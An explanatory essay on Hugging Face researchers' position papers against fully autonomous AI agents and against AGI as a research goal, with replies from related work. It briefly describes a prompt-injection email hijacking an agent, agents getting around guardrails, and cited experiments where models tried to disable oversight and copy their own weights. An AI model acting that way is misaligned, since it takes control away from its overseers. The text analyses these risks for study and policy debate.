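# The case by Hugging Face ethics researchers against AGI as a goal and against fully autonomous AI agents

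## Who made the case, and in which two papers

In February 2025, two papers criticizing the direction of AI development came out two days apart. Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. An AI agent is software that makes its own plan for reaching a goal and carries it out in several steps, and the four researchers object to agents that can do this beyond the limits people have set. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* has sixteen authors, two of them from Hugging Face. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term for, roughly, an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The sixteen authors think AGI is a bad north-star goal, meaning a single goal that guides a whole research field.

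Both are position papers, which argue for a view rather than report an experiment. They draw on examples, reasoning and other people's studies. Testing either paper therefore means checking whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them.

### Hugging Face

Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021) described Hugging Face as a 60-person company, founded in 2016 and based in New York. Its main product is a website where developers share models and the data for training them. Many of the models are open, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run or modify it on their own machines. The company also does its own research. It lists tooling, datasets and open models as its science team's three areas of work, and the team's releases include smolagents, a free toolkit for building AI agents.

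The critics of autonomous agents therefore worked at the same company as people who help others build agents. Their employer also had a stake in the AGI question, since a site that hosts models for many different purposes probably does better when people use many models than when a few companies sell a single closed model for everything. That stake is relevant context, but it is no reason to think the arguments are wrong.

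### What an agent is, and why companies were selling agents

If someone wants a trip to Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot writes an itinerary and leaves the booking to the user, while an agent can also make the booking. An agent is usually a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a calendar. The model generates an action, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate the next action. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished, when it reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person steps in.

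Mitchell and her colleagues define agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". In a non-deterministic environment, the same action can have different results on different days, because a website has changed its layout, for example, or a flight has sold out. An agent can then make a new plan, while a fixed script would break. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, a write-up of a conversation held a month after the paper came out, applies this definition to *fully autonomous* agents, but the researchers mean it for agents in general. They use "fully autonomous" only for the top of a five-level scale, where an agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

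Companies can charge more for an agent that does some or all of a worker's job than for a chatbot that saves the worker some time on a task. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the large developers were looking for what would come next. In October Anthropic released a feature that let its Claude model operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. Google presented Gemini 2.0 in December as a model for an "agentic era", and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Mitchell and her colleagues noted, however, that firms had avoided releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it.

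The authors drew on this marketing as well as the scientific literature, and they complained that both generally used "agent" for programs with very different amounts of freedom.

### Two meanings of AGI

The term "AGI" is a bigger problem, because people who use it disagree about what would count as having built AGI. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, proposed instead that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI.

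A system could meet the charter's definition of AGI without passing Chollet's test, or the reverse. If a system does most paid work better than people do, with little supervision, but fails some odd visual puzzle that a child can solve, it is AGI by the charter but not by Chollet's test. If nobody can find such a puzzle for another system, but it has to wait for a person's approval at every step, it passes Chollet's test but isn't "highly autonomous" as the charter requires. Two laboratories could therefore each announce AGI, or deny that the other had it, while agreeing on all the facts.

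The term AGI is used in politics anyway. On January 21, 2025, sixteen days before the AGI paper appeared, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank told President Trump at the White House launch of Stargate, a data center project, to expect AGI within his term. When Hendrix asked Mitchell what was wrong with that goal, she began by wondering what listeners thought Son meant.

### The four Hugging Face researchers

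Margaret Mitchell is the first author of the agents paper and one of sixteen authors on the AGI paper. She is a computer scientist, and much of her early work was on technology for people with disabilities. From 2005 to 2012 she applied machine learning to neurological disorders and assistive tools at Oregon Health and Science University, according to TWIML's *Margaret Mitchell*. At Microsoft Research she worked on getting computers to describe images in words. She then founded and co-led the Ethical AI group at Google, and she joined Hugging Face in August 2021. Many AI researchers know her for model cards, short documents in which developers state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people.

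She told Hendrix that the goal of AI in assistive work is to help people, not to reach AGI. She thinks careful questions about whether a tool does help people get sidelined when everyone is chasing something grander. She is still at the company, as a researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist, according to RecSys' *Keynotes*, the speaker list for a 2026 conference on recommender systems.

Avijit Ghosh is the only other person who co-wrote both papers. He studies the fairness of machine learning systems and the policy that governs them, and is also an associate researcher at the University of Connecticut, according to ITIF's *Avijit Ghosh*. He too has stayed at Hugging Face, where he is now Lead Technical AI Policy Researcher, according to his company profile, *Avijit Ghosh*.

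The remaining two have left Hugging Face. Sasha Luccioni, who signed only the agents paper, led the company's work on AI and climate and became known for measuring the emissions of AI models. The agents paper cites her measurements when it lists carbon emissions among the risks of the models that agents run on. In May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, former head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, as reported by Goldman (2026) in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. The firm advises businesses on the environmental impact of their AI, and Luccioni lists herself as its Chief Scientific Officer.

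Giada Pistilli is a philosopher who wrote her doctoral thesis at Sorbonne University on the ethics of conversational AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli*, she was Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face, where she also oversaw the platform's content moderation policy. She wrote about the ethics of AGI as early as 2022 but did not co-write the AGI paper. She now works on model behavior at Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models.

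So "the Hugging Face researchers" is a label for where four people worked in February 2025. Two of them work there now.

### How each paper came about

Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli posted the agents paper on February 4, 2025 on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review, and last revised it on October 20. No conference or journal appears to have published it. They thank three other people for "significant contributions", including Aymeric Roucher, who worked on smolagents, so at least one person who built agent software contributed to the argument.

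The AGI paper took much longer. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, its first author, told Hendrix that it began in the spring of 2023, when the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested bringing together a very large group of people to think about AGI and write a critique of it. Blili-Hamelin had not been especially interested in AGI until then, but he was drawn in by a parallel that he and his co-author Leif Hancox-Li had noticed. Critics of research on human intelligence and critics of AI testing had reached the same conclusions, apparently independently, about what goes wrong when someone tries to measure a vaguely defined ability. The group's members did not all agree with one another, and Blili-Hamelin said that once he started reading, he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful".

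The AGI paper went on arXiv on February 6, 2025. That July it appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, under the formal title *Position: Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). Peer review gives it a standing that the agents paper lacks. But acceptance doesn't amount to endorsement, because reviewers can accept a position paper if they think the argument deserves a hearing, whether or not it persuades them.

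Only two of the AGI paper's sixteen authors, Mitchell and Ghosh, were at Hugging Face, so the paper should not be taken as the company's view. Others were at Google, which is itself trying to build AGI, and at universities. Eryk Salvaggio was a visiting professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Blili-Hamelin did the work as an independent researcher before taking a job at a Canadian bank. Part of the funding came from US public research grants, including one from a program on fairness that the National Science Foundation runs with Amazon. Mitchell told Hendrix that people at Hugging Face do not speak as a whole, and that she might represent the views of some of her colleagues but not of everyone.

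### A kind of system, and a way of setting goals

The two papers share two authors and came out in the same week, but they make different demands. The agents paper argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy, because the risks to people grow as people hand over control and it finds no clear benefit in handing over all of it. In the AGI paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that treating AGI as the goal aggravates six "traps", their word for obstacles to choosing good research goals, and that the field should pursue many specific goals instead.

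A project can conflict with one paper and not the other. Suppose a company builds an agent only to keep its own servers running, and lets it write and execute any code. The AGI paper gives no reason to object, because the goal is specific, but the agents paper says not to build it. A laboratory that trained ever larger models in pursuit of AGI would be doing what the AGI paper warns against. If it gave those models no tools, so that they could only answer questions, it would not be building a fully autonomous agent.

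Shortly after the agents paper came out, a Chinese startup called Butterfly Effect released an agent named Manus. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that its makers presented it as both fully autonomous and general AI, the two claims she had been urging people to think twice about. She called it "an example of the things I was worried about".

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" also discusses AGI, but more mildly than the AGI paper does. It acknowledges an argument that AGI would have to be fully autonomous, in which case the paper's position would count against building AGI at all. It answers that if developers do build AGI, they should build it without full autonomy, because "humans should always maintain some level of control". Someone could accept that and still think AGI an acceptable goal, though Mitchell and Ghosh, who signed both papers, evidently do not. The condition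 is harder to meet than it looks under OpenAI's charter, which includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. Whether a highly autonomous system could still leave people enough control depends on where the line falls on the scale of autonomy.

Neither paper proposes a general halt to AI development, unlike the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mitchell and her colleagues want to preserve "beneficial semi-autonomous functionality", meaning agents that decide some steps themselves while people control what they are able to do. "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" suggests spreading computing power more evenly across different goals and approaches, which would allow plenty of AI research to continue.

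## The case against fully autonomous agents, and replies to it

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by whether the model or a person decides what the program does. It adapts the scale from the launch post for smolagents, Hugging Face's toolkit. Suppose someone types "set up half an hour with Dana and Luis next week" into a program at each level.

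| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | The wording. It drafts an invitation, which the program displays. | Everything else. The user picks a time and sends the invitation. |
| Router | Which ready-made routine to run, "new meeting" or "change a meeting". | What each routine does, and how. |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter: the calendar, Tuesday at 10, two guests. | Which tools exist. The program makes the one call and stops. |
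| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop. It sees that Luis is away on Tuesday, emails him two other times and books the one he accepts. | Which tools exist. |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of that, plus new code. No tool can reach the calendar at Luis's firm, so the model writes a program to get into it and runs it. | Nothing, according to the authors, who list only the system as in control. |

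At every level of autonomy below the highest, developers have written all the actions an agent can take, even if they can't predict which ones it will take or in what order. A fully autonomous agent can also create new actions. Under the definition in the February 2025 text, its code can go "beyond predefined constraints". The definition was reworded that October.

### Fourteen values

To work out what changes from level to level, the authors collected statements from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about what agents are, what they can do and what harm they might cause. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on fourteen values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness.

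Each value got one or more of three marks. The first is for inherent risk, which comes from the underlying model and is there at every level of autonomy. A language model that makes things up will do so whether it is drafting one invitation or running a company's calendar. The second is for risk that grows with autonomy, and the third is for values where more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk. Accuracy, for example, has an inherent risk that autonomy makes worse. A user can easily correct a wrong date in a draft, but a wrong date early in a long chain of actions spoils everything that follows. In the body of the paper, nine values have the mark for risk that grows with autonomy. The other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) have the mixed mark.

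Full autonomy makes the clearest difference in security. An attacker can try to hijack an agent that reads email by sending it a message containing an instruction, such as "forward every calendar entry to this address". If developers wrote all of the agent's tools, they can leave out any way of contacting strangers, so a hijacked agent cannot carry out the instruction. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to contact them. Mitchell said in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* that security and privacy have not advanced enough to handle the foreseeable problems with agents. That version of the objection would weaken as security improved.

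One safety concern is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. An agent allowed to rename files and delete old ones could rename a current file so that it looks old, then delete it. The authors also fear that an agent could build a process that gets around a guardrail, a limit people have set on it. If it uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, it could delete files or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off any warning. The authors see a safety benefit in robots that defuse bombs or work in dangerous factories, but they still mark safety as a value where risk grows with autonomy.

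The authors rate assistiveness as mixed. They accept that agents can help more at each higher level of autonomy. An agent that books a meeting saves more effort than one that drafts an invitation. One of the authors' own examples is an agent that helps a blind user get around busy staircases. Against these benefits they weigh the jobs people lose when companies use agents instead of employees, and the harm from relying on an agent too much.

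All of this is conceptual analysis. Mitchell and colleagues did not run agents at different levels of autonomy and count the failures. An appendix table uses colors to show the balance of benefit and risk for each value at each level, but they note that the colors do not represent absolute levels of risk. The body of the paper rates humanlikeness as riskier with more autonomy and equity as mixed, while the appendix rates equity as riskier and humanlikeness as mixed. This inconsistency does little damage to the argument, but it suggests that the ratings depend a good deal on judgment.

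### From less control to a ban

The case for the ban rests on the claims that risk grows as people give up control and that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" to offset that risk. The scale adds a reason to worry about the top level in particular, where an agent could write code that overrides any control people still have.

The fact that risk grows with autonomy doesn't by itself justify a ban at any particular level, just as knowing that driving gets riskier with speed isn't enough to set a speed limit. To justify a line just below full autonomy, the paper has to identify something that changes there, and its security argument offers a good candidate. But the appendix makes the line harder to defend, because it describes the safety risks of multi-step agents, which the paper would allow, as already "impossible to predict or prevent". If that is true, it's hard to see why multi-step agents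 are acceptable, and if it is exaggerated, some of the entries for fully autonomous agents may be too.

The paper's historical example is a nuclear false alarm. It says that in 1980 computers wrongly showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking different warning systems against each other. But the paper's footnote cites a news story about a scare in 1979.

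There were false alarms in both years. On November 9, 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the US–Canadian command NORAD reported a Soviet missile attack, apparently because of routine testing of an overworked computer system. The Archive puts the number of missiles on the warning screens at 1,400. The figure of 2,200 comes from a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, whose military assistant is supposed to have woken him at 3 a.m. with the news. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also dates that call to November 9, 1979, but General William Odom's notes from the time suggest that Brzezinski may have mixed up two alarms. More false alarms followed on June 3 and June 6, 1980, and on June 6 some Strategic Air Command crews scrambled and started their engines, according to a White House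 memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). So 1980 may be the right year for the incident the paper describes, in which case the footnote points to the wrong alarm.

In either year, the example fits the scale poorly. The warning computers did not make plans, choose tools or write code, so they would belong near the bottom. Their errors were dangerous because people were using the output to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A router connected to a missile, with a model choosing between "launch" and "wait", would be only one step up from the bottom, but far more dangerous than an agent that can write and run any code on a computer with no network connection. The false alarm is therefore weak evidence that danger rises with the five levels. It is a good reason to keep people between a warning and a launch, and the authors do say that human judgment matters most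 in high-stakes decisions.

### What counts as fully autonomous, and what it is good for

The paper's definition of full autonomy requires code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code. Many ordinary products fit the table. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of "agent", wrote in March 2026 that coding agents are agents that "can both write and execute code", and he gave Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as popular examples. If a programmer runs one of these in a sealed environment, such as a computer with no network access that holds only copies of the files the agent needs, it still writes and runs new code. It is therefore fully autonomous by the table but not by the definition, because it can't go beyond the constraints the programmer set.

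The authors oppose a whole class of tools that programmers already use if we go by the table, but only agents that can get past the limits people set if we go by the definition. The definition gives them a much narrower position that is easier to defend. It also fits their reasons better, since they fear an agent overriding human control, and writing code is dangerous mainly as a way of doing that. But much then depends on whether the limits hold, and they don't always. PBS reported in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

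The claim of "no clear benefit" also needs to be narrowed. The paper's appendix lists a benefit of full autonomy for six of the fourteen values, including "Complete automation of complex processes" under assistiveness and "Potential breakthrough solutions" under sustainability. The intended claim is probably that full autonomy offers no clear benefit over a multi-step agent. The appendix gives that reading some support, since under sustainability it already lists "Novel climate solutions" for the multi-step agent, which sounds about as good. But these are short phrases in a table, and the paper does not compare what the two kinds of agent can do. Coding agents are an obvious test. They are useful largely because nobody has to write a tool in advance for every job, and a multi-step agent with a fixed set of tools can't match that.

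### The objections the authors answer

Mitchell and colleagues discuss two opposing views. The first is that agents don't need to be divided into levels. They reply that levels clear up confusion over the word "agent" and let them single out the kind they think is a particular problem. That seems right, but someone could accept the levels and still want to build agents at the top level.

According to the authors, supporters of fully autonomous agents think such agents could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. For the point about human error, the authors cite an interview with Alex Garland, who directed the film *Ex Machina*, though they could have chosen a stronger opponent. They also mention hopes that AGI would help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. They don't dispute any of these benefits, and answer only with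 their condition that people keep some control over any AGI.

That answer would fail if AGI had to be fully autonomous, as the authors take the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig to have argued in 2020. But Totschnig uses the term differently. In *Fully autonomous AI*, he notes that engineers generally use "autonomy" for an artificial agent's capacity to operate without human guidance, whereas he means by a fully autonomous AI one that can choose its own goals. Some philosophers think no AI would do this, because changing its final goal would be a bad way of achieving the goal it already has. Totschnig disagrees, and considers the ability to reconsider one's goals part of being intelligent.

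Having your own goals is different from being free to run any code. Mitchell and colleagues would call an agent fully autonomous if it broke into a dozen computers to arrange the meeting with Dana and Luis, even though it would still be pursuing the goal its user gave it. A system that came up with its own goals but could only print text would be autonomous in Totschnig's sense and a simple processor on the five-level scale. So even if AGI would choose its own goals, that doesn't mean people would have to let it run whatever code it wrote. The authors' answer still holds, although a system with its own goals might well be harder to control.

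### A second call for a ban

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also focus on goals in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a position paper from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. They use a three-level scale from 1990. At the first level, a system achieves objectives set by people; at the second, it adapts to changes in its environment; and at the third, it develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives "without responsible human oversight". They reject any time limit on a ban, such as ending it once the technology is safer, because some of their arguments do not depend on the state of the technology.

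They give twelve arguments, and the best ones add evidence from tests of AI models, which Mitchell and colleagues lack. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after the researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Some also tried to copy out their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because of the strong nudge, the experiments show what models can do under pressure but don't measure how often they would do it in normal use. Still, this behavior would make a fully autonomous agent hard to control.

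Several of the other arguments, such as those about bias, job losses and blind trust in AI, apply to AI in general, including chatbots. Adewumi and colleagues also point to a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to over 600 from February 2023. The rise came soon after ChatGPT's release, when far more people were using AI and far more journalists were writing about it. The count isn't broken down by how autonomous the systems were, so it can't show that autonomy caused the rise.

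They also respond to six counterarguments. One is that people slow AI down, so society would advance faster without them in the loop. Adewumi and colleagues reply that this would leave people redundant and without a sense of their own value. That may be true, but they don't say how to weigh that harm against the benefits of faster progress, such as a cure that a medical researcher might welcome despite feeling redundant.

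Another counterargument draws on Kant, who held that acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles rather than desires. On this view, a truly autonomous AI would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues answer that people are autonomous and often behave unethically. A Kantian could reply that people are not acting autonomously when they do so. A more practical problem is that nobody knows how to check whether an AI is autonomous in Kant's sense before giving it access to sensitive systems such as bank accounts.

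Adewumi and colleagues are more convincing when they reply to the counterarguments that developers can make AI friendly or that safety measures will be enough. Developers already try to do both, yet training on human feedback has itself encouraged models to get high scores in unintended ways, and models have continued to misbehave in tests despite the safety measures. Adewumi and colleagues want "responsible human oversight", but they leave developers and others to decide what that means in each case, so a developer who glanced at a log once a week could claim to be providing it.

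### A scale based on the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes possible forms of oversight in much more detail. It cites Mitchell and colleagues' call for a ban, but its own scale is based on what the user does. Someone arranging the meeting could be an operator, who does the scheduling and asks the agent for suggestions, or a collaborator, who emails Dana while the agent looks for a room. A consultant would give preferences when the agent asked for them. An approver would only sign off on the invitation or help when the agent got stuck. An observer could only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

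The model and the tools can be the same in all five cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the two scales can rank the same agent very differently. A coding agent that must consult its user before every action is fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' table, but has little autonomy by Feng, McDonald and Zhang's. A scheduling agent with a fixed set of tools, running for months with nothing but an off-switch, is at the top of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale but only a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues' scale is more useful to a developer worried about what an agent can do, while the user-based scale is better for finding out whether anyone is in a position to stop it.

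Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight, however. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that approvers may stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. They argue that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user's approval first pose similar risks if the approval is a simple click. This is a problem for the idea that risk rises steadily as people give up control, since people can formally keep control but hardly use it.

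They also propose that a government agency or another outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. To find that level, testers would first have the agent do a set of tasks alone. If it failed, they would give it more and more help until it reached a passing score. But an agent could fail without help either because its developers built it to wait for approval or because it isn't good enough. Testers couldn't tell which from the score alone, so they would have to rely on records of what help the agent asked for. Otherwise the test would mix up autonomy and capability, which its designers set out to separate.

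### The best case for full autonomy

Direct defenses of full autonomy are rare, but Adewumi and colleagues name two. Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed fully autonomous AI based on existing machine learning methods, but acknowledged that such a system could meet its performance goals by making wrong decisions. Riesen (2022) made a moral case for fully autonomous weapons, provided they can "reliably adhere to the laws of war". Adewumi and colleagues ask whose laws those would be and how anyone would check that a weapon follows them. The second question is harder, because Riesen's argument applies only to weapons that pass such a check, and nobody has specified one.

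Feng, McDonald and Zhang make the stronger case for fully autonomous agents, although they think the risks of agents at the top of their scale may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They describe two situations in which building one could make sense. In one, the material is so complex that the user can't follow it, and the user's input introduces errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They give no measured example, but if such tasks exist, more human control makes the results worse, which Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't account for. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

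Mitchell and colleagues could accept both points and still keep their ban if they stuck to their definition and dropped the wording of their table. If a closed environment successfully contains an agent, the agent is not running code beyond the limits people set. A user whose corrections make things worse should stop correcting the agent's work, but the developer can still decide beforehand which files and networks the agent can reach. Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep the off-switch even at the highest level of their autonomy scale.

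## The case against AGI as the goal of AI research, and replies to it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a bad goal because it aggravates six "traps", or obstacles to choosing goals well. The paper doesn't define AGI, because disagreement over the term's meaning is part of its argument.

### The six traps

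The Illusion of Consensus arises when people share a word and assume that they share a goal. "AGI" appears so often in headlines, papers and advertising that it feels familiar, and few people ask what a speaker wants to build. *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* quotes the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". The paper does not object to contested terms in general. People who study privacy or fairness also disagree about what the word means, but many of them know that they disagree. Salvaggio (2025), one of the paper's sixteen authors, adds an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began with a system that does basically anything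 a person could do behind a computer, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that calculators and automatic telephone switchboards would fit the second description.

Supercharging Bad Science describes three bad habits among researchers. The first is setting goals so vague that nobody can say what result would count as failure. Its example is a 2022 paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word for something people do. The second is confusing engineering, which tests whether a system works, with science, which tests whether it works for the reason proposed. In Salvaggio's comparison, a bridge that bears weight doesn't confirm that bridges understand gravity. The third is presenting exploration as confirmation. Researchers try many things, find one that works and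 write it up as if they had set out to test it. Anyone who looks at enough results will find a few good ones by luck, so a pattern found that way needs a fresh test. Having AGI as the goal makes these habits easier to get away with, because almost any result can pass for a step towards it.

Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up how well the agent does in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. It gives no extra weight to the environments people live in, and calling this quantity "intelligence" is a judgment about which abilities are worth having, even though the formula looks neutral. The paper compares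 intelligence with health, another word that both describes someone and expresses approval of their condition.

In a Goal Lottery, a goal wins because of money, circumstances or luck, without enough scientific, engineering or social merit to justify it. The paper's main example is chasing the top score on a popular benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A top score brings money and prestige, but it can be a poor guide to real-world performance, because the questions may have leaked into the model's training data or its developers may have tuned it to the test. The paper raises concerns even about Chollet's ARC puzzles, which were meant to encourage more varied research. It argues that intense media attention turned ARC into another score to chase.

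Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. Developers incur generality debt when they call a system general and put off deciding what it should be good for. Generality Debt lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as performing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike anything in training, and handling images as well as text. A model can be general in one of these ways and not in another. A system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no normal operating conditions under which testers could check it. Mitchell told Hendrix that "general" training data is really a collection of many particular things, from newspapers to NSYNC fan fiction, and that developers who don't examine what it contains can't predict how the system will behave.

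Normalized Exclusion is the habit of setting goals without involving the people they affect or the experts who know the subject. The paper cites reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter, and the paper questions whether a focus on profit leads to the most useful products, especially for minority groups. The example is slightly weak evidence of exclusion, since two companies writing a contract don't usually consult the public about its terms. It is stronger evidence against the idea that AGI only needs a clearer definition, because a profit figure is very precise and still a strange goal for a science.

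### Does AGI make these problems worse?

None of these problems began with AGI. In their conference slides, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the pursuit of AGI "catalyzes known issues in AI". Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the bad-science section exists independently of AGI, but that AGI's vagueness makes them much worse.

The paper gives plenty of evidence that the problems exist, but much less that pursuing AGI makes them worse. It doesn't compare research aimed at AGI with similar research that isn't, and some of its examples even suggest that the goal makes little difference. It criticizes the "imagination" paper, which has AGI in its title, but makes much the same complaint about a paper in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark use the vague term "world model" and investigate whether language models represent space and time. Its example of a good idea losing a Goal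 Lottery is the long neglect of deep learning, which happened when few researchers were aiming for AGI.

Someone could test the claim by matching papers that give AGI as their motivation with papers on similar models that don't, then counting how many in each group state a hypothesis in advance or hold up when others repeat the work. Until somebody does this, the claim rests on the proposed mechanism, which is more believable for some traps than for others. A vague goal does make it easier for researchers to talk past one another and to count any result as progress. It is less clear how much the goal of AGI adds to the inequality in computing power. AGI projects do depend on enormous computing power, and a few large companies run most of them, but a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users would want huge data centers even if AGI were not a goal.

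Some evidence also suggests that researchers were not under the Illusion of Consensus. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 57% that recent research had brought it significantly closer. They also knew the subject was controversial. The survey was done before ChatGPT, and its questions were about whether AGI matters, not what it means. Still, the illusion may be more common among politicians and investors than among the AI researchers for whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote their paper.

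### Would better definitions be enough?

The strongest opposing view the authors consider is that AGI is a good goal but is poorly defined, so researchers should improve the definitions. Their main example is *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It rates systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with people. The levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". *Levels of AGI* classed the ChatGPT of the time as emerging AGI.

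Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues' work with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, which helps against the Illusion of Consensus. They also see value in its levels, which are modeled on the ones for self-driving cars. If standard-setters attach specific risks to each level, they have to say openly which harms they care about, and that helps against Presuming Value-Neutrality.

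The paper gives three reasons for rejecting the view anyway. First, the view conflicts with the paper's recommendations to set specific goals, pursue many of them and include more people in choosing them. People often adopt AGI because they want one grand vision for the whole field, and a better definition would still leave the field with a single vision. This reason won't persuade anyone who wants that, so it needs separate support. The paper offers some by citing research in which groups with varied approaches solved problems better. It also accepts that a single goal is sometimes right, as it may be for the climate crisis.

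Their second reason is hype. However carefully researchers define AGI, "intelligence" and "general" sound like promises to meet countless needs, and people with something to sell can attach their own hopes or fears to them. I think this is the best of the three reasons, because no definition in a research paper would have changed what Masayoshi Son told the president. But the same argument may apply to the word "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence", and they don't propose renaming the field.

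The third reason is that a quest for AGI makes people lose sight of human needs. The authors argue that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI. OpenAI, whose stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, could adopt it without changing anything. The authors reply that there are established ways to find out whether a tool helps its users, such as patients or scholars. These methods work once someone has named the tool and the users, but by then they have a specific goal, and the overall one adds little.

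They also concede that they "cannot rule out" efforts that reduce these problems while keeping AGI as the goal. They say that people will probably keep disagreeing about how to define AGI, so they could not plausibly claim to have surveyed every version of it.

### A definition with a score

The most ambitious attempt to supply such a version came eight months later. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They take ten of these abilities, adapt human tests for each and score each out of ten, so a total of 100 is AGI.

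| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This answers some of the complaints quite well. Hendrycks and colleagues make clear what they mean by AGI and which abilities GPT-5 lacked. One of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, specializes in the psychological theory, so the relevant discipline was represented. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a method for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for fixing its ten areas in advance. This prevents a developer from choosing only the tests its model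 passes and calling the result general.

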